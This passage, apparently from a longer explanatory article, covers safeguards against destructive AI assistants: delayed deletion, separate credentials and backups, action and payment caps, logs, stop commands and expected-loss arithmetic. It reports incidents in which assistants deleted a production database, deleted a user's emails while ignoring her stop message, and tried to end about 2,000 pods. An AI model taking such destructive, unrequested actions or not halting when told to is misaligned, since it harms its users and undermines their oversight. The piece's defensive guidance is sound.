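All of these have time limits. Railway's API now waits 48 hours before it deletes anything. If that rule had applied in April, the wait would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before a company that closes for the weekend reopened. Crane noticed straight away, but someone who leaves an assistant running on a Friday evening might not.

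A trash folder doesn't protect against mistaken deletions if the assistant can empty it. An assistant that tidies a Gmail inbox should therefore have the "gmail.modify" scope, which doesn't allow permanent deletion, rather than full mailbox access.

A stricter test for backups is whether the credential that can delete the original can also delete the copy. PocketOS's backups failed this test, and copies in several places can fail it too if they all belong to one account. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the data of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, despite copies in several regions, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). The fund recovered using a backup with another company. The mistake was Google's and didn't involve AI, but a shared credential creates the same weakness. At home, a disk kept in a drawer is safer from deletion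 than a folder synced to a second laptop, because syncing usually copies the deletion too.

How much data is missing then depends on the age of the backup. With a nightly copy outside Railway, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an assistant can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. Several people on Hacker News pointed out that an ordinary confirmation step would achieve little, because an assistant that holds the token can answer "yes" or make the second call. This is a good objection when the assistant is overreaching, but it may not apply to an honest mistake. One commenter had built services that respond to a dangerous request with a list of what it would change and a code for going ahead. If Railway had replied that the volume held live data, the assistant might have noticed that its guess about staging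 was wrong. Delaying the deletion is a more reliable way to protect a company's records, because it works whether the assistant is overreaching or mistaken.

### Caps, separate accounts and logs

A limit on the number of actions helps when harm builds up one action at a time. If Gmail or OpenClaw had allowed only 20 deletions an hour, Yue would have lost 20 messages by the time she reached her computer. Crane complained that Railway had no such limit, but one wouldn't have helped him, because the assistant made only one deletion.

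Limits should also cover how much a single command can affect. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a company's servers). It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The automated check caught this, but a fixed rule against stopping more than, say, ten pods at once would have caught it too, with no need to judge what the user wanted.

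The simplest way to limit financial losses is to connect the assistant to an account with little money in it. Citi and Wells Fargo hold customers responsible for an assistant's mistakes, so a customer can lose whatever money the assistant can reach. An account with $500 in it limits the loss to $500, unless the bank covers a shortfall from the customer's savings or with an overdraft. The account also needs its own login, because an assistant that logs in with a password shared by two accounts can probably move money between them.

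Logs show which actions to reverse, though they can't reverse them. With a record of every message that OpenClaw had moved, Yue could have restored only those and left the ones she had trashed herself. The log also has to show who acted. Railway's API handled the assistant's request just as it would have handled one from a script, so the assistant needs its own credential. The assistant shouldn't be able to alter or disable the log. By default, Claude Code's automated check blocks attempts to disable logging.

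### A stop that takes effect at once

Yue's messages failed because OpenClaw's emergency stop worked only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't match because it contained a second word. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that replaced this list, shows the old version.

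The developers soon added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop commands, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). The current help page, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists all three phrases that Yue typed but no longer lists "wait". By default, any other message sent during a run only guides the model, so the run would continue after "leave my emails alone".

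One argument for a stop button is that a frightened person shouldn't have to remember the right phrase. But the button works only if it triggers code that halts the task. When a user clicks "stop" on an assistant in Slack, Slack notifies the app, but the app's developer has to write that code, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped*. If the developer leaves it out, the task may continue.

The most reliable way to stop an assistant is from outside the model. The user can end the process, as Yue eventually did, or revoke the assistant's access at the service, although some tokens keep working for up to an hour after that. OpenClaw's help page tells users to ask the assistant to end background processes, which may not work if the assistant itself is malfunctioning. It is worth testing the stop during a harmless task, from both the phone and the computer.

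A stop button would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the loss took nine seconds and a person can't read a command, understand it and react in that time. Actions that fast need a delay before they run or a backup to restore from.

### Expected loss, and what the average hides

A rough calculation shows how much these controls are worth:

*expected loss = number of actions × error rate × loss per error that nobody can undo*

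Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant makes 500 payments a month, gets one in 1,000 wrong, and loses an unrecoverable $2,000 with each error. The expected loss is 500 × 0.001 × $2,000, or $1,000 a month. Approval prompts and automated checks reduce the error rate, while undo reduces the loss per error. If the user could recover three quarters of every mistaken payment, the expected loss would fall to $250 a month.

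A cap of $200 per payment also reduces the last term:

| | No cap | $200 cap per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per month | $1,000 | At most $100 |
| Loss in a month with one error | $2,000 | At most $200 |
| Loss if one fault affects all 500 payments | $1,000,000 | At most $100,000 |

The capped figures are upper limits because the cap would block a $2,000 payment outright, and only errors of $200 or less would get through. This assumes the assistant doesn't split the blocked payment into ten payments of $200. The drawback of the cap is that the user has to handle every legitimate bill above $200.

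In the version without a cap, $1,000 is the average monthly cost. If errors are independent, about 61% of months have none and cost nothing, 30% have one and cost $2,000, and the remaining 9% cost $4,000 or more. Most people who can afford the average can probably tolerate that variation.

If errors were instead a thousand times rarer and a thousand times larger, at one in a million actions and $2 million each, the expected loss would still be $1,000 a month. But after five years and 30,000 payments, there would be a 97% chance that nothing had gone wrong, and the user would have good reason to think the assistant was safe. A single error could still bankrupt them. Yue's weeks with the test inbox were similarly reassuring, but even less informative, because the inbox was too small to trigger the failure.

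Errors may not be independent either. An assistant that misreads one invoice in a supplier's new format will probably misread every invoice in that format, so the table includes a fault that affects all 500 payments. Without a cap, such a fault would cost $1 million in the month it happened, and if it happened once in 1,000 months, it would add another $1,000 to the monthly average. With the cap on each payment, it could still cost $100,000. If the assistant could pay only from an account holding $5,000, the loss could not exceed $5,000.
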